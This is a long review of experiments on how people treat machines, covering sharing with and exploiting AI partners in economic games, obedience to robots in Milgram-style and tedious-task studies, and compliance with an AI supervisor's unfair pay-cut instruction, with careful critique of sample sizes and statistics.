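People were much less concerned about a bot that stood to receive money than about a human in the same position. But they punished a selfish bot almost as often as a selfish human, and a bot that punished selfishness gained almost as much trust as a human who did the same. Makovi and colleagues did not show that these reactions were identical, since their data are consistent with a punishment rate up to 13 percentage points lower for bots. Still, people seem more willing to apply human norms to what a machine does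 than to what it might receive.

Makovi and colleagues argue that the 59 per cent who shared with a bot did so to show other people that they were trustworthy. Trustors sent 63 per cent of their money to people who had shared with a bot and 27 per cent to people who had refused. With the invented stakes, those transfers would be worth 189 and 81 points after tripling. A Helper who gave a bot 50 points would therefore receive 108 more from the Trustor than one who refused, so even a completely selfish Helper who foresaw this would share.

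The reasons participants gave are consistent with this. When the Beneficiary was human, 47 per cent mentioned a higher principle such as morality, compared with 21 per cent when it was a bot. The share who gave a strategic reason, wanting to impress Trustors or earn more from them, fell only from 35 to 30 per cent.

### What people think a bot wants

In a separate survey in 2022, Makovi and colleagues explained the game to 299 people and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with statements about its players. Agreement that bots feel a desire or need for money averaged 25.7, compared with 83.1 for humans. Agreement that bots behave as if they wanted money, because of how people program them, averaged 64.6. Answers were similar when the statements were about getting likes on Twitter or avoiding a ban from Wikipedia.

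Reinecke and colleagues took this as a sign of confusion, but that overstates how confused the participants were. Someone can say that a chess program wants to win and mean only that it plays as if it did. The survey also recorded only opinions, with no money at stake. Makovi and colleagues did not report whether people who thought a bot wanted money were more likely to share with one. If people share to impress a human onlooker, they don't need to have a view on what the bot wants.

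### Telling people what others think

If people are unsure whether anyone expects them to share with a bot, knowing what others think should matter. Makovi and colleagues asked 2,514 people to guess how many others believed that a Helper should share, or that a Punisher should punish. People generally underestimated the agreement. Those who guessed higher also reported a larger difference in trust between a generous Helper and a selfish one. A ten-point increase in perceived agreement went with an increase of about 2.6 points in that difference. The relationship was reliable but weak, as the full statistical model explained less than 7 per cent of the variation.

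Two further experiments tested the effect of telling Trustors that most people thought Helpers should share. In one, Trustors from the 2019 experiment returned a year later and read that 93 per cent of participants held this view. Bots that shared with humans gained 55 points of trust, up from 44, but humans who shared with bots gained no more than before. In the other, Trustors were randomly assigned to read a similar message or none. Humans who shared with bots gained 46 points among Trustors who read the message and 37 among those who did not, while bots that shared gained nothing extra from the message.

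Both results exclude people who did not believe the message. In the first experiment, only 52 per cent believed that so many people favoured sharing with bots. When Makovi and colleagues included the disbelievers in their analysis of the second experiment, the effect was no longer significant. The experiments measured how much people trusted those who shared, so they do not show that anyone would share more with a bot after learning that others approve.

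### Taking advantage of a cooperative AI

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) studied what people do when, unlike in Makovi's game, no other person is watching. In nine experiments, nearly 2,000 people played single games for money against either an anonymous human or an AI. The AI copied the choices humans had made in the same game, and in the first experiments participants read that its developers wanted it to reason much as humans do.

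In the trust game, the first player could stop, which gave both players 30 points, or pass the decision to the second player. The second player then chose between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for their partner. Each point was worth two cents, so taking everything earned the second player an extra 60 cents at the expense of a partner who had just taken a risk. Among second players, 75 per cent chose the equal split when their partner was human, but only 34 per cent did when it was an AI.

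People took advantage of the AI when doing so earned them more money. Neither distrust nor a wish to beat the machine explains the gap. Before choosing, 79 per cent of second players expected a human partner to cooperate, and 83 per cent expected an AI to. They then chose knowing that their partner had already cooperated. In another game, people could finish ahead of a cooperative partner only by earning less themselves, and they cooperated about as often with the AI (80 per cent) as with a human (86 per cent).

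Karpus and colleagues then designed a game in which the partner's help was plainly kind, because it risked losing money with no chance of gaining any. Afterwards, the participant could split the winnings, a dollar each, or take two dollars and leave nothing. Only 22 per cent of participants repaid a kind AI by splitting, compared with 43 per cent for a kind human. Those who took everything reported less guilt when the partner was an AI than when it was a human.

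*Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) describes another possibility, a theory that people cooperate intuitively because cooperation works in daily life. They might extend this habit to machines unless something makes them stop and think. Karpus and colleagues checked whether people had deliberated more when they faced an AI and concluded that extra deliberation did not explain their results.

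### Who receives the machine's winnings

A machine cannot spend the money that people share with it. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed the instructions of 160 earlier experiments and found that 132 never told participants what happened to the machine's earnings. Participants could assume that the money went to the experimenter, to a programmer or to nobody, and each assumption gives a different reason for sharing.

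Von Schenk and colleagues tested whether sharing with a machine depends on who gets its earnings. They had 899 people in the United States repeatedly choose between two ways of dividing money with a partner. The sharing rate was 29.9 per cent when the partner was a human, and about 24 per cent when it was a machine whose earnings went to another participant or to its programmer. The rate fell to 13.4 per cent when the machine itself "earned" the money, and to 9.4 per cent when nobody did. Among people who were told nothing about the earnings, it was 14.5 per cent, close to the rate when the machine "earned" the money. The researchers suspect that people who aren't told believe whatever makes it easier to keep the money.

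Most of the generosity toward machines in this experiment was therefore directed at the human behind them. This supports the rival explanation that people respond to the provider or owner, at least where money is concerned. But people sometimes exploit an AI partner even when humans benefit from its earnings. Karpus and colleagues repeated their trust game with an AI that earned money for the institution it represented, and people still took advantage of it. An institution may be too remote for people to care much about it.

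In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT made decisions on behalf of a specific participant, who received the winnings. People still trusted less often when ChatGPT decided (62 per cent, compared with 74 when the person decided) and cooperated less often in a game like the ones above (49 compared with 56 per cent). In many sessions, each participant made one choice in case a person was deciding and another in case ChatGPT was, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently. When participants could not tell which was deciding, they behaved much as they did toward a person.

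### Japan and the United States

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) ran two of the 2021 games with 600 people in Japan, using translated instructions and similar stakes. In the trust game, 56 per cent of second players in Japan split the money with a cooperative AI, and 66 per cent split it with a human. In the United States, 34 per cent split it with a cooperative AI. In the other game, where both players choose at the same time, people in Japan cooperated about equally often with humans (41 per cent) and AI (42 per cent).

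The paper's abstract describes exploitation of AI as "absent in Japan", which overstates the evidence. People there shared less with the AI than with a human in the trust game, by ten points, and the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. The evidence for a difference between the two countries is stronger, though the difference was statistically significant only in the trust game.

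People who had exploited an AI also reported more guilt in Japan than in the United States, with averages of 2.5 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. Americans who had exploited a human reported an average of 1.5. These averages cover only people who exploited their partner, and those who would have felt guiltiest may have shared instead. Karpus and colleagues mention earlier research in which people in Japan were more likely to believe that robots can feel, but they did not measure this belief in their own participants.

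### Language models as partners

Newer experiments let people talk with the machine before they choose. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,152 students in China to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Players had a new partner each round and exchanged messages before choosing. In half of the sessions, participants knew whether their partners were humans or machines. The machines ran on GPT-4 with instructions to be cooperative, selfish or fair. A fair machine was supposed to balance both players' interests, with a slight preference for its own.

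People cooperated significantly less with the cooperative machines, which kept every promise, than with humans. They cooperated with the fair machines, which sometimes broke promises, about as often as with other people. This is a problem for a company that wants its assistant to be always obliging, and it fits Karpus's finding that people take advantage of reliable kindness. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fair machines seemed more human because their cooperation was conditional. However, they did not vary promise-breaking separately, so something else about the fair machines could explain the result.

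People cooperate far more when their partner stays the same. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated games against GPT-5.2 or a human. Without chatting, participants cooperated with the AI in 49 per cent of rounds. A single chat before each game raised this to 84 per cent, and a chat before every round raised it to 85 per cent. With the same opportunity to chat, people cooperated with the AI about 8 percentage points more than with a human, but this difference faded in later games.

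Self-interest can explain much of this. Each player earned 30 points per round when both cooperated and 17 when both defected, while a player who defected against a cooperator earned 37. Each round had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another, so games lasted five rounds on average and steady cooperation was worth about 150 points. If a player defected and their partner then defected for the rest of the game, the player could expect 37 points in the first round and 17 in each of four more, or 105 in total. GPT-5.2 usually began by cooperating and punished defection for longer than people did, so even someone with no regard for machines had good reason to cooperate with it.

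People also used different strategies with the two kinds of partner. With a human, the most common was tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, but tit-for-tat did not appear with the AI, where the most common strategy was to cooperate whatever the partner did. The two strategies are hard to tell apart because cooperation seldom broke down, but the result suggests that people kept closer track of what a human partner did. Anwar and Georgalos had no human pairs who played without talking, so we can't tell whether conversation removed a reluctance to cooperate with machines or whether people had no such reluctance in this game to begin with.

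### Which norm applies?

In *Prosocial behavior towards machines* (2021), a research review that builds on the idea of computers as social actors, Nielsen, Pfattheicher and Keijsers argue that similar processes lead people to help machines and humans: seeing the machine as somewhat human, placing it in a social category, responding to social influence, and feeling social emotions. The last two help to reconcile Makovi's results with Karpus's. Makovi's game had an onlooker whose trust was worth earning, a social influence missing from Karpus's game. Guilt is a social emotion, and Americans felt little of it toward an AI. The games differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive, but these two processes would explain why most people shared with a random bot in front of a Trustor while two-thirds took everything from a cooperative AI in private.

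People also seem unsure which norm applies. Wang and colleagues offered participants a bonus for guessing how often others in their group had cooperated. People who had met the fair machines mostly expected cooperation, and those who had met the selfish ones expected defection. Those who had met the cooperative machines were split between expecting others to repay the kindness and expecting them to exploit it. Across the experiment, these guesses were more strongly related to a person's own cooperation than any other belief measured. But participants guessed after playing, and someone who had just exploited a machine ten times may have wanted to believe that others had done the same.

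The norm of transaction may leave room for this disagreement. Reinecke and colleagues ask in what sense anyone can benefit an AI at all. Someone who thinks nobody can benefit an AI may accept that partners owe each other a fair return and still conclude that they owe the AI nothing. The participants who gave up five cents to spare a pleading chatbot faced a different choice, because taking the money meant doing something that looked like harm to the chatbot. In Karpus's game, taking the money only left an AI without points it could not use.

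## Robots that order people to carry on

The role hypothesis also covers obedience to machines, which the money games did not require. Orders that people would rather not follow are the best test of the hypothesis. Researchers in Canada, the United States and Poland have used robots to press people to continue dull work and, in one experiment, to keep giving someone electric shocks. They all adapted a method that the psychologist Stanley Milgram developed at Yale University in the early 1960s.

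### Milgram's design

Milgram told participants he was studying how punishment affects learning. Each participant played the "teacher" and tested the memory of a "learner", who was secretly working for Milgram and sat in the next room. After each mistake, the experimenter told the teacher to press the next of 30 switches on a shock generator, which ran from 15 to 450 volts. The learner received no shocks but cried out as the voltage rose.

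When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter responded with up to four prompts. He first said "Please continue", then that the experiment required the teacher to continue, then that continuing was absolutely essential, and finally "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused after the fourth prompt, the experiment ended.

*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) brought together the results of Milgram's many versions of the experiment, which show that the orders made a very large difference. In the standard version, 25 of 40 people continued to 450 volts. Only 1 of 40 did when the experimenter gave no directions and teachers chose the level of each shock themselves.

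Psychologists still disagree about why people obeyed. Milgram thought that they entered an "agentic state", in which they saw themselves as carrying out someone else's will and did not feel fully responsible. Grzyb and Doliński (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, defend this view but also describe a rival one, that people obeyed because they dreaded confronting the experimenter. In versions where people could stop without a confrontation, an average of 11 per cent went to the end, compared with an average of 55 per cent in versions where they had to defy him openly to stop.

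Both explanations suggest that people should obey a robot less readily than a human, because a robot cannot take responsibility for what happens and defying one in person is probably less embarrassing. If people obey a robot anyway, they may be holding the humans who put it in charge responsible.

Ethics committees no longer allow the full procedure. The usual replacement, which the psychologist Jerry Burger introduced in 2009, stops at the tenth switch, or 150 volts. In the version that Grzyb and Doliński use at SWPS University in Poland, an actor of about 50 plays a psychology professor and gives the participant a 45-volt shock to show that the machine works. He then sits about three metres away while the learner makes ten mistakes. The learner grunts at first and later cries out in pain. Participants hear or read at least three times that they can leave and keep their payment of 100 zlotys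 (just over $20). A clinical psychologist explains the deception afterwards.

Grzyb and Doliński also removed the learner's final demand to be let out, so people could press all ten switches without ignoring a request to stop. In their standard condition, 36 of 40 people pressed all ten.

### Eighty minutes of renaming files

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, replaced the shocks with a tedious task. Participants at the University of Manitoba changed the extensions of image files by hand, from ".jpg" to ".png". The researchers told them that this would provide data for machine learning systems, which need many examples. The files came in batches of 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000, and participants did not know how many batches there would be.

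Half of the participants worked under a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat, and half under Nao, the small humanoid robot used in the switch-off experiments. Both were called Jim, and the robot spoke in a childlike voice. The researchers introduced the robot as highly advanced artificial intelligence, but a hidden operator in the next room controlled its speech and gestures.

James Young and Derek Cormier, two of the researchers, describe what happened when someone tried to stop in *Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014). Jim first said, "Please continue. We need more data." If the person insisted, Jim said that they had not collected enough data yet, then that it was essential to continue, and finally that the experiment required it. A person who still refused could stop. If the person gave in, the prompts started over the next time they tried to leave. The researchers had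 already told participants, twice aloud and once in writing, that they were free to go.

With the human in charge, 86 per cent of participants stayed for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46 per cent with the robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* describes the difference as significant, but the groups may have been very small. The smallest groups of similar size that fit these percentages are 14 people with the human, of whom 12 stayed, and 13 with the robot, of whom 6 stayed. With those numbers, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, and the true rate for the robot could be anywhere from about 19 to 75 per cent.

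Many participants negotiated with the robot, using logical arguments and proposing compromises, and many of them then went back to work. According to Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It*, people complained more crudely to the robot than to the actor, sometimes swearing at it. This fits the idea that defying a robot is less embarrassing than defying a person. Some also made small talk, asking the robot whether it could dance or what its favourite film was.

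After the session, some participants said the robot might have been broken. They had kept renaming files anyway, so they were not just taking advice from a robot they thought competent. Yet 76 per cent considered the robot a legitimate authority, and they found it hard to say why.

Several people looked nervous or guilty when the robot announced that it was telling the lead researcher the session had ended. One said, "Don't tell him that! Jim, I didn't mean that", and apologised, explaining that they hadn't wanted to stop the research. This person was polite to the robot but seemed worried about what a human would think.

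The same laboratory later tested other machines. In *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) report that 38 per cent of participants stayed to the end under a disc-shaped robot like a vacuum cleaner, and 50 per cent under a computer server with sounds and flashing lights. The figures for the human and the small humanoid were again 86 and 46 per cent. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body on obedience, though their groups were too small to rule one out. The results do not support human-likeness as the explanation, since participants obeyed the server at least as often as the robot with a face.

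### Obeying slowly, or for less time

In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) repeated the file-renaming task in Poland with Pepper, a larger humanoid robot. They found that 63 per cent obeyed the robot and 75 per cent obeyed a human, a gap of 12 points compared with 40 in Manitoba. A 12-point gap at these rates is statistically significant only if each group has at least about 115 people, so the percentages alone do not establish that the robot had less authority.

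The difference in how people worked was larger. According to SWPS University, people renamed an average of 355 files under the human supervisor and 224 under the robot, 37 per cent fewer. The average time per file was 23 seconds under the human and 82 under the robot. If someone paused for more than ten seconds, the supervisor urged them to continue.

At 82 seconds each, 224 files would take more than five hours, but both averages for the robot can be correct if the researchers worked out each person's time per file and then averaged across people. Suppose three people each work for 80 minutes. One renames 480 files, at 10 seconds each, another 240, at 20 seconds each, and the third only 20, at 240 seconds each. They average 247 files per person and 90 seconds per file, because the slowest person greatly raises the second average. A few people who barely worked could therefore explain much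 of the jump from 23 to 82 seconds. The number of files is a better measure of how much the group as a whole got done.

Working slowly is a form of partial compliance, since a person can stay in the chair and count as obedient while doing almost nothing. Maj interprets the slower pace as a loss of motivation when a machine is supervising. People may also have been slower because they spent more time listening to a robot that was new to them, or waiting for it to finish speaking.

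*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) reports an American experiment that measured how long people kept complying, which is more informative than counting how many complied. Researchers asked 60 people to practise finding military vehicles in blurry radar images until they felt ready for a test. A coach named Alex gave feedback after each image. Alex was a woman, a Nao robot or a modified Roomba vacuum cleaner, and was either beside the participant or on a video screen. The first four times a participant tried to move on to the test, Alex urged them to keep practising, ending with "it is absolutely essential that you continue". The fifth attempt ended the session.

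After first trying to move on, people continued for an average of 21.5 minutes when the coach was human, compared with 9.6 minutes for Nao and 9.8 for the Roomba. The difference between the human and each robot was significant (p < 0.001), but the difference between the two robots was not (p = 0.93). Participants also examined another 86 images for the human, compared with 28 for Nao and 32 for the Roomba. With a robot, they gave up sooner but spent about as long on each image and were just as accurate, whereas Maj's participants worked more slowly for a robot.

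The researchers had rigged the scores so that participants always appeared to be just above the pass mark. This gave people a reason to doubt Alex's advice, so ten extra minutes of practice suggests some deference to the robots. But participants were also told in the prompts that they could improve, and practising more on a coach's recommendation is closer to taking advice than to following an order.

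Among the people with robot coaches, more conscientious people continued for longer, but more agreeable people did not. The researchers suggest that the robots were not human enough for people to worry about getting along with them, but that a general work ethic still mattered.

In a second study, 91 cadets at the United States Air Force Academy did the same task. They continued for about 28 minutes with a human coach and for about 8 to 11 minutes with the robots, which now included Baxter, a humanoid about six feet tall. Neither military training nor a more imposing machine seems to have given robots much more authority. The human coach was a fourth-year cadet and most participants were in their first year, so she already outranked them, while the robots had only the rank the experiment gave them.

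People sometimes obey a virtual character as readily as a human. In 2019, Schneeberger and colleagues had either a virtual character or a human on a video call ask people to perform up to 18 increasingly embarrassing tasks, such as dancing like a chicken. About 45 per cent of people completed all 18, whoever gave the instructions, and they reported similar levels of stress and shame.

### Orders to hurt someone

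People who follow dull or embarrassing orders lose time or dignity, but they do not harm anyone else. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) used the ten-switch version of Milgram's experiment to test whether people would hurt another person on a robot's orders. A professor gave the instructions to 20 participants, and a robot following a fixed script gave similar instructions to another 20.

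Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that 18 of the 20 people in each group pressed all ten switches and the other two withdrew. Of the two who disobeyed the professor, one refused at the seventh switch (105 volts) and the other at the ninth (135 volts). The two who disobeyed the robot both refused at the eighth (120 volts). According to Maj, the researchers knew of no earlier study in which people were willing to hurt someone on a robot's orders.

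Grzyb and colleagues concluded that participants reacted the same way whether a professor or a robot gave the instructions. This is the strongest evidence that people obey robots. It is surprising because people obeyed a robot less than a human when the task was only boring, and they should have more reason to refuse when the task is to hurt someone.

One possible explanation is the length of the task. A person can press ten switches fairly quickly, and each shock is only 15 volts stronger than the last. But renaming files for 80 minutes leaves plenty of time to get fed up with a robot. People may also think that researchers who let a robot run a dangerous-looking experiment must have made sure it was safe. There may also be nothing to explain, because with 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

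### What groups of twenty can show

A result of 18 out of 20 is only an estimate of how many people in general would obey. To find the range of plausible rates, suppose that each person obeys with probability *p*. The probability that at least 18 of 20 will obey is then

190*p*¹⁸(1 − *p*)² + 20*p*¹⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*²⁰.

The three terms give the probabilities that exactly 18, exactly 19 and all 20 people obey. If 68 per cent of people would obey the robot (*p* = 0.68), the terms add up to about 0.025, so 18 or more people in a group of 20 would obey about once in 40 attempts. A similar calculation gives an upper limit of about 99 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore about 68 to 99 per cent for both the robot and the professor.

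The interval for the difference between the two is also wide. The best estimate is zero, but the data are consistent with a robot's obedience rate being anywhere from about 21 points lower than a professor's to about 21 points higher. The 12-point gap that Maj and colleagues found is within this range and would amount to two or three people in a group of 20.

The experiment was too small to show that robots and professors have equal authority. With 18 of 20 people obeying the professor, an exact test would have found a significant difference only if 11 or fewer had obeyed the robot. If 12 had obeyed it, a rate of 60 per cent compared with 90, the difference would still have been "non-significant". The experiment could have detected only a large drop in obedience, but it did show that many people will follow a robot's harmful orders.

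If the true rate were 90 per cent in both groups, researchers would need about 150 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the rates differed by less than ten percentage points.

Obedience in this procedure is usually so high that it has little room to differ between authorities. An earlier replication at the same university, covered in The Psychologist, also found an obedience rate of 90 per cent. *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which people followed harmful orders from a woman as readily as from a man. If nearly everyone obeys whoever is in charge, we learn more from the experiment about the situation than about the particular authority.

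The number of prompts people need can be more informative than the number who refuse. In their 2025 experiment, Grzyb and Doliński had some participants teach the learner the material before testing him. Of the 40 who taught him, 31 pressed every switch, compared with 36 of the 40 who only tested him, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.13). But those who had taught him were more hesitant, needing significantly more prompts to continue (p = 0.025). A robot might likewise need more prompts than a professor to get people to the tenth switch.

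### Whose authority?

The main objection to all these experiments is that people may have been obeying the university and the researchers, with the robot only passing on their wishes. The prompts encourage this because they appeal to the research ("We need more data", "The experiment requires that you continue") and never to the robot's own position. In Manitoba, some participants realised that a person was controlling the robot. *Aye, robot* (UM Today, 2014) quotes Cormier and colleagues' own observation that people may deflect the authority role from the robot to a person.

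Milgram's variations show how far authority can extend beyond the person who has it. The figures below come from Haslam and colleagues.

| Who directed the shocks | People who continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| An experimenter in the room, at Yale | 26 of 40 |
| An experimenter in the room, in a shabby office in Bridgeport | 19 of 40 |
| An absent experimenter, through recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
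| An absent experimenter who had left a phone number | 9 of 40 |
| Another participant whom the experimenter had put in charge | 11 of 20 |
| Another participant who had not been put in charge | 4 of 20 |

Fifteen people followed recorded instructions all the way to the highest voltage. They were obeying the man who had made the recording, rather than accepting the recording as their superior. Participants who obeyed a robot with a fixed script may likewise have been obeying whoever wrote the script.

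The prestige of the university may matter less than the objection suggests. Fewer people obeyed in Bridgeport than in the matching version at Yale, but the difference could be due to chance. When Haslam and colleagues analysed 21 of the versions together, they found eight factors that reliably affected obedience. These included the experimenter's legitimacy and his distance from the participant, but not the status of the setting. In a more recent experiment with 40 people in each condition, Doliński also found that people obeyed more when the experimenter was physically present. A robot in the room may have a similar effect, but if a human experimenter stays nearby, some of the apparent obedience to the robot could be due to the human.

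A related theory is that people continue because they identify with science and want the research to succeed. *Engaged followership and toxic science* notes that 11 of 46 of Milgram's participants said unprompted in interviews that they had given the shocks because they were convinced the experiment was important. The Manitoba participant who didn't want to stop the research may have felt the same way.

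Grzyb and Doliński reject this theory. They argue that willing followers of science would not have been so distressed or needed so many prompts. They also cite an experiment in which people obeyed just as often when they thought they were helping with a commercial marketing test. This is a good reply to the claim that people obey out of devotion to science, but it does not answer the objection about robots, because people also organise a marketing test, pay the participants and expect them to finish.

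Geiskkovitch and colleagues came closer to a direct test by comparing a robot that seemed to act on its own with one that participants knew was under remote control. If participants obey the human behind the robot, they should obey more when they know a person is controlling it. They found no such effect, but this is only weak evidence against the objection because the groups were small.

The gap between humans and robots in the dull tasks does not refute the objection either. The same university backed both, so the gap shows that people respond to who or what gives the order. But perhaps only a human experimenter adds personal authority to the university's. All of the obedience to the robot could then still be due to the university.

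A more basic problem with the objection is that human authority is often borrowed too. The "professor" in Poland was an actor, and people obeyed him because of the position he seemed to hold. In Milgram's experiments, 11 of 20 people obeyed another participant whom the experimenter had put in charge, but only 4 of 20 obeyed one who had suggested the shock levels himself. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.048), and the instructions differed in other ways, but the result suggests that being given a role can itself produce obedience. If an institution can give an ordinary person authority this way, it may be able to do the same for a robot. In that case, the objection explains where a robot's authority comes from but doesn't show that people ignore its role.

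To find out whether the robot has any authority of its own, researchers would have to have it contradict the humans running the study. Milgram tried something similar with two experimenters, one telling the teacher to stop and the other to continue, and only 4 of 20 people went to the end. If a professor told people to stop and a robot told them to carry on, it would be hard to say that anyone who kept pressing the switches was obeying the university.

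## AI supervisors that give unethical instructions

The robots that ordered people to keep pressing switches had no power over them once the session ended. A supervisor at work can damage someone's career, which gives people a stronger reason to obey. In four experiments published in 2023, with 1,701 participants in total, an AI or human supervisor told people to treat a single parent unfairly. People followed the AI's instructions less closely than the human's, but they did not ignore them.

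### A pay cut for a single parent

In the first experiment, 491 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk imagined they were personnel officers at a company in financial difficulty. They had to recommend a salary cut of up to $5,000 for Jamie Williams, a 28-year-old personal assistant who earned $38,500 a year and was the single parent of a two-year-old. The researchers gave no information about how well Williams worked, so nobody could use poor performance to justify a large cut.

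Participants first proposed their own figure. Their supervisor then told them that Williams, as a single parent, would probably be absent more often than other employees, and that the cut should therefore be $4,151. After reading this, participants made their final recommendation. A separate group of 151 people rated the instruction 2.1 on average, on a scale from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right).

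The supervisor was either Alex Davie, a senior personnel specialist, or CompNet, an AI program that various companies supposedly used. To make the message an order rather than a suggestion, the researchers told participants that they worked with this supervisor every day and that the supervisor evaluated their performance and decided their promotions and pay rises. Good evaluations depended on reducing costs. An organisational chart showed the participant one level below the supervisor. Refusing could therefore harm the participant's career in the scenario, but it had no real consequences for them.

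The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the supervisor's figure:

adherence = (final figure − first figure) ÷ (supervisor's figure − first figure).

Scores run from 0 for ignoring the instruction to 1 for adopting the supervisor's figure. The average was 0.31 with the human supervisor and 0.24 with the AI. A person who first proposed a cut of $1,000 and then moved toward the supervisor's figure by the average amount would end at about $1,977 with the human and $1,756 with the AI, so the AI's instruction would still cost Williams an extra $756 a year.

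Many people must have hesitated and moved only part of the way, rather than obeying completely or refusing. If every score had been 0 or 1, an average of 0.31 would have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.46, but the actual figure was 0.32.

### The same gap with real money

The second and third experiments used the same story, but participants heard the instruction in a recorded voice. The researchers also varied how much of a mind the supervisor seemed to have. The fourth experiment used a different task, in which participants thought a real person would lose money.

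| Experiment | People | Adherence to human | Adherence to AI | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay cut, written instruction | 491 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2. Pay cut, AI without emotions | 443 in all | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 2. Pay cut, AI with emotions | | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 3. Pay cut, human with strong empathy and foresight | 447 in all | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 3. Pay cut, human with little empathy or foresight | | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.06 (not significant) |
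| 4. Bonus for a partner | 320 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.29 is fairly small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the human supervisor would have moved further about 58 times out of 100, compared with 50 if the type of supervisor made no difference.

In the fourth experiment, participants chatted for a few seconds with a real partner and then recommended a bonus of up to a dollar for them, based on how well they expected the partner to do in a concentration task. An average performance was worth 50 cents. The researchers showed every participant the same invented profile, which described the partner as an unemployed single parent with a child under three. After participants proposed a bonus, their human or AI supervisor wrote in a chat box that single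 parents of young children are often tired or distracted, and that the bonus should be 8 cents. A person who started at 50 cents and moved by the average amount would have ended at about 33 cents with the human supervisor and 38 with the AI. The researchers revealed the deception afterwards, and no partner lost any money.

This is the best evidence that the gap also appears in real decisions, but it is a weaker test of obedience. The supervisor was now a "survey instructor" who could not offer promotions, and the message presented the 8 cents as a prediction. Participants could earn up to 20 cents for judging their partner's performance correctly, so they had a reason to use the figure if they believed it. Some may have trusted a person's prediction about tired parents more than a program's.

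### Following an AI less is not the same as refusing it

The experiments show that people follow an AI supervisor less than a human one, but they are less informative about whether people obey an AI supervisor at all. Adherence of 0.24 to 0.29 suggests that the AI had some influence, but people often move toward a number they have just read, even when it doesn't come from someone with authority. The researchers took their measure from studies of advice, and no group received the figure of $4,151 from a colleague or an AI assistant. So we can't tell how much of the movement was due to the supervisor's position, whether the supervisor was an AI or a human.

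An AI supervisor that has less influence on each person can still be as dangerous overall as a human manager, because one program can instruct any number of employees. At the rates in the bonus experiment, an AI would have as much total influence as a human manager if it directed about 40 per cent more people.

Other experiments suggest that working under a restrictive algorithm can make people behave worse. *It's not my responsibility* describes two work simulations, with 276 and 256 participants, in which an algorithm gave people either less or more freedom to decide. In the first, people with less freedom more often acted against customers' interests to benefit the organisation. In the second, people with less freedom felt less responsible for the harm and shifted responsibility to an authority, which could be a person or the technology itself. This resembles Milgram's "agentic state".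 But both groups worked with algorithms, so the experiments do not show whether a restrictive human boss would have had a stronger effect.

People may find it slightly easier to blame a human than an AI. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), 633 people judged others who had received advice. When someone followed selfish advice, the judges gave the adviser an average responsibility score of 37.8 if it was human and 35.7 if it was an AI. That difference is tiny, given that individual answers typically varied by about 26 points, and the study tested advisers rather than supervisors. If an AI supervisor does give people less of an excuse, this probably explains only a small part of the gap.

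### Perceived mind

The pay-cut researchers looked for an explanation in what participants wrote about their decisions. They used BERT, an early language model, to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then tested how well these numbers predicted the person's scores on four questionnaires. The correlation was 0.28 for the supervisor's perceived mind, 0.27 for how prejudiced the supervisor seemed, 0.09 for fear that the supervisor would take revenge, and 0.05 for the belief that the two would affect each other in future. The researchers pursued perceived mind, which fitted earlier research, although its correlation was only slightly higher than that for prejudice.

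Participants rated the AI 1.8 points lower than the human on a seven-point scale of perceived mind, and those who gave higher ratings followed the instruction more. The researchers estimated that the AI's lower perceived mind reduced adherence by 0.14, twice the total gap of 0.07 between the AI and the human. Taken literally, this means people would have followed the AI more than the human if both had seemed to have equally capable minds. A likelier explanation is that the decision to follow the instruction partly affected the ratings. Participants rated the supervisor after deciding, and someone who had just agreed to a large pay cut had reason to believe the supervisor had thought it through.

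The second experiment avoided this problem by changing the AI's apparent mind directly. One AI was again called CompNet, spoke in a robotic voice and had low computing power and no emotions. The other was called Alex Davie, spoke in a human-like voice and had high computing power and the ability to feel emotions. People attributed more mind to the second AI (3.3, compared with 2.5 for CompNet and 4.4 for the human), but average adherence was 0.27 for each AI. If adherence had risen with perceived mind as steeply as in the first experiment, the difference between the two AIs would have been about 0.07, which is close to the largest difference the data allow. The equal adherence therefore counts against perceived mind as the explanation, but not decisively.

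In the third experiment, the researchers instead varied how much of a mind the human supervisor seemed to have. People followed a supervisor known for compassion and careful planning much more closely than one who had difficulty with both. They followed the second supervisor no more closely than the AI, even though they thought he had more of a mind. Perceived mind may explain why people prefer some human bosses to others, but perceived competence would explain the result just as well, because a manager who has trouble planning ahead also sounds bad at the job.

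### Whose behaviour depended most on the supervisor

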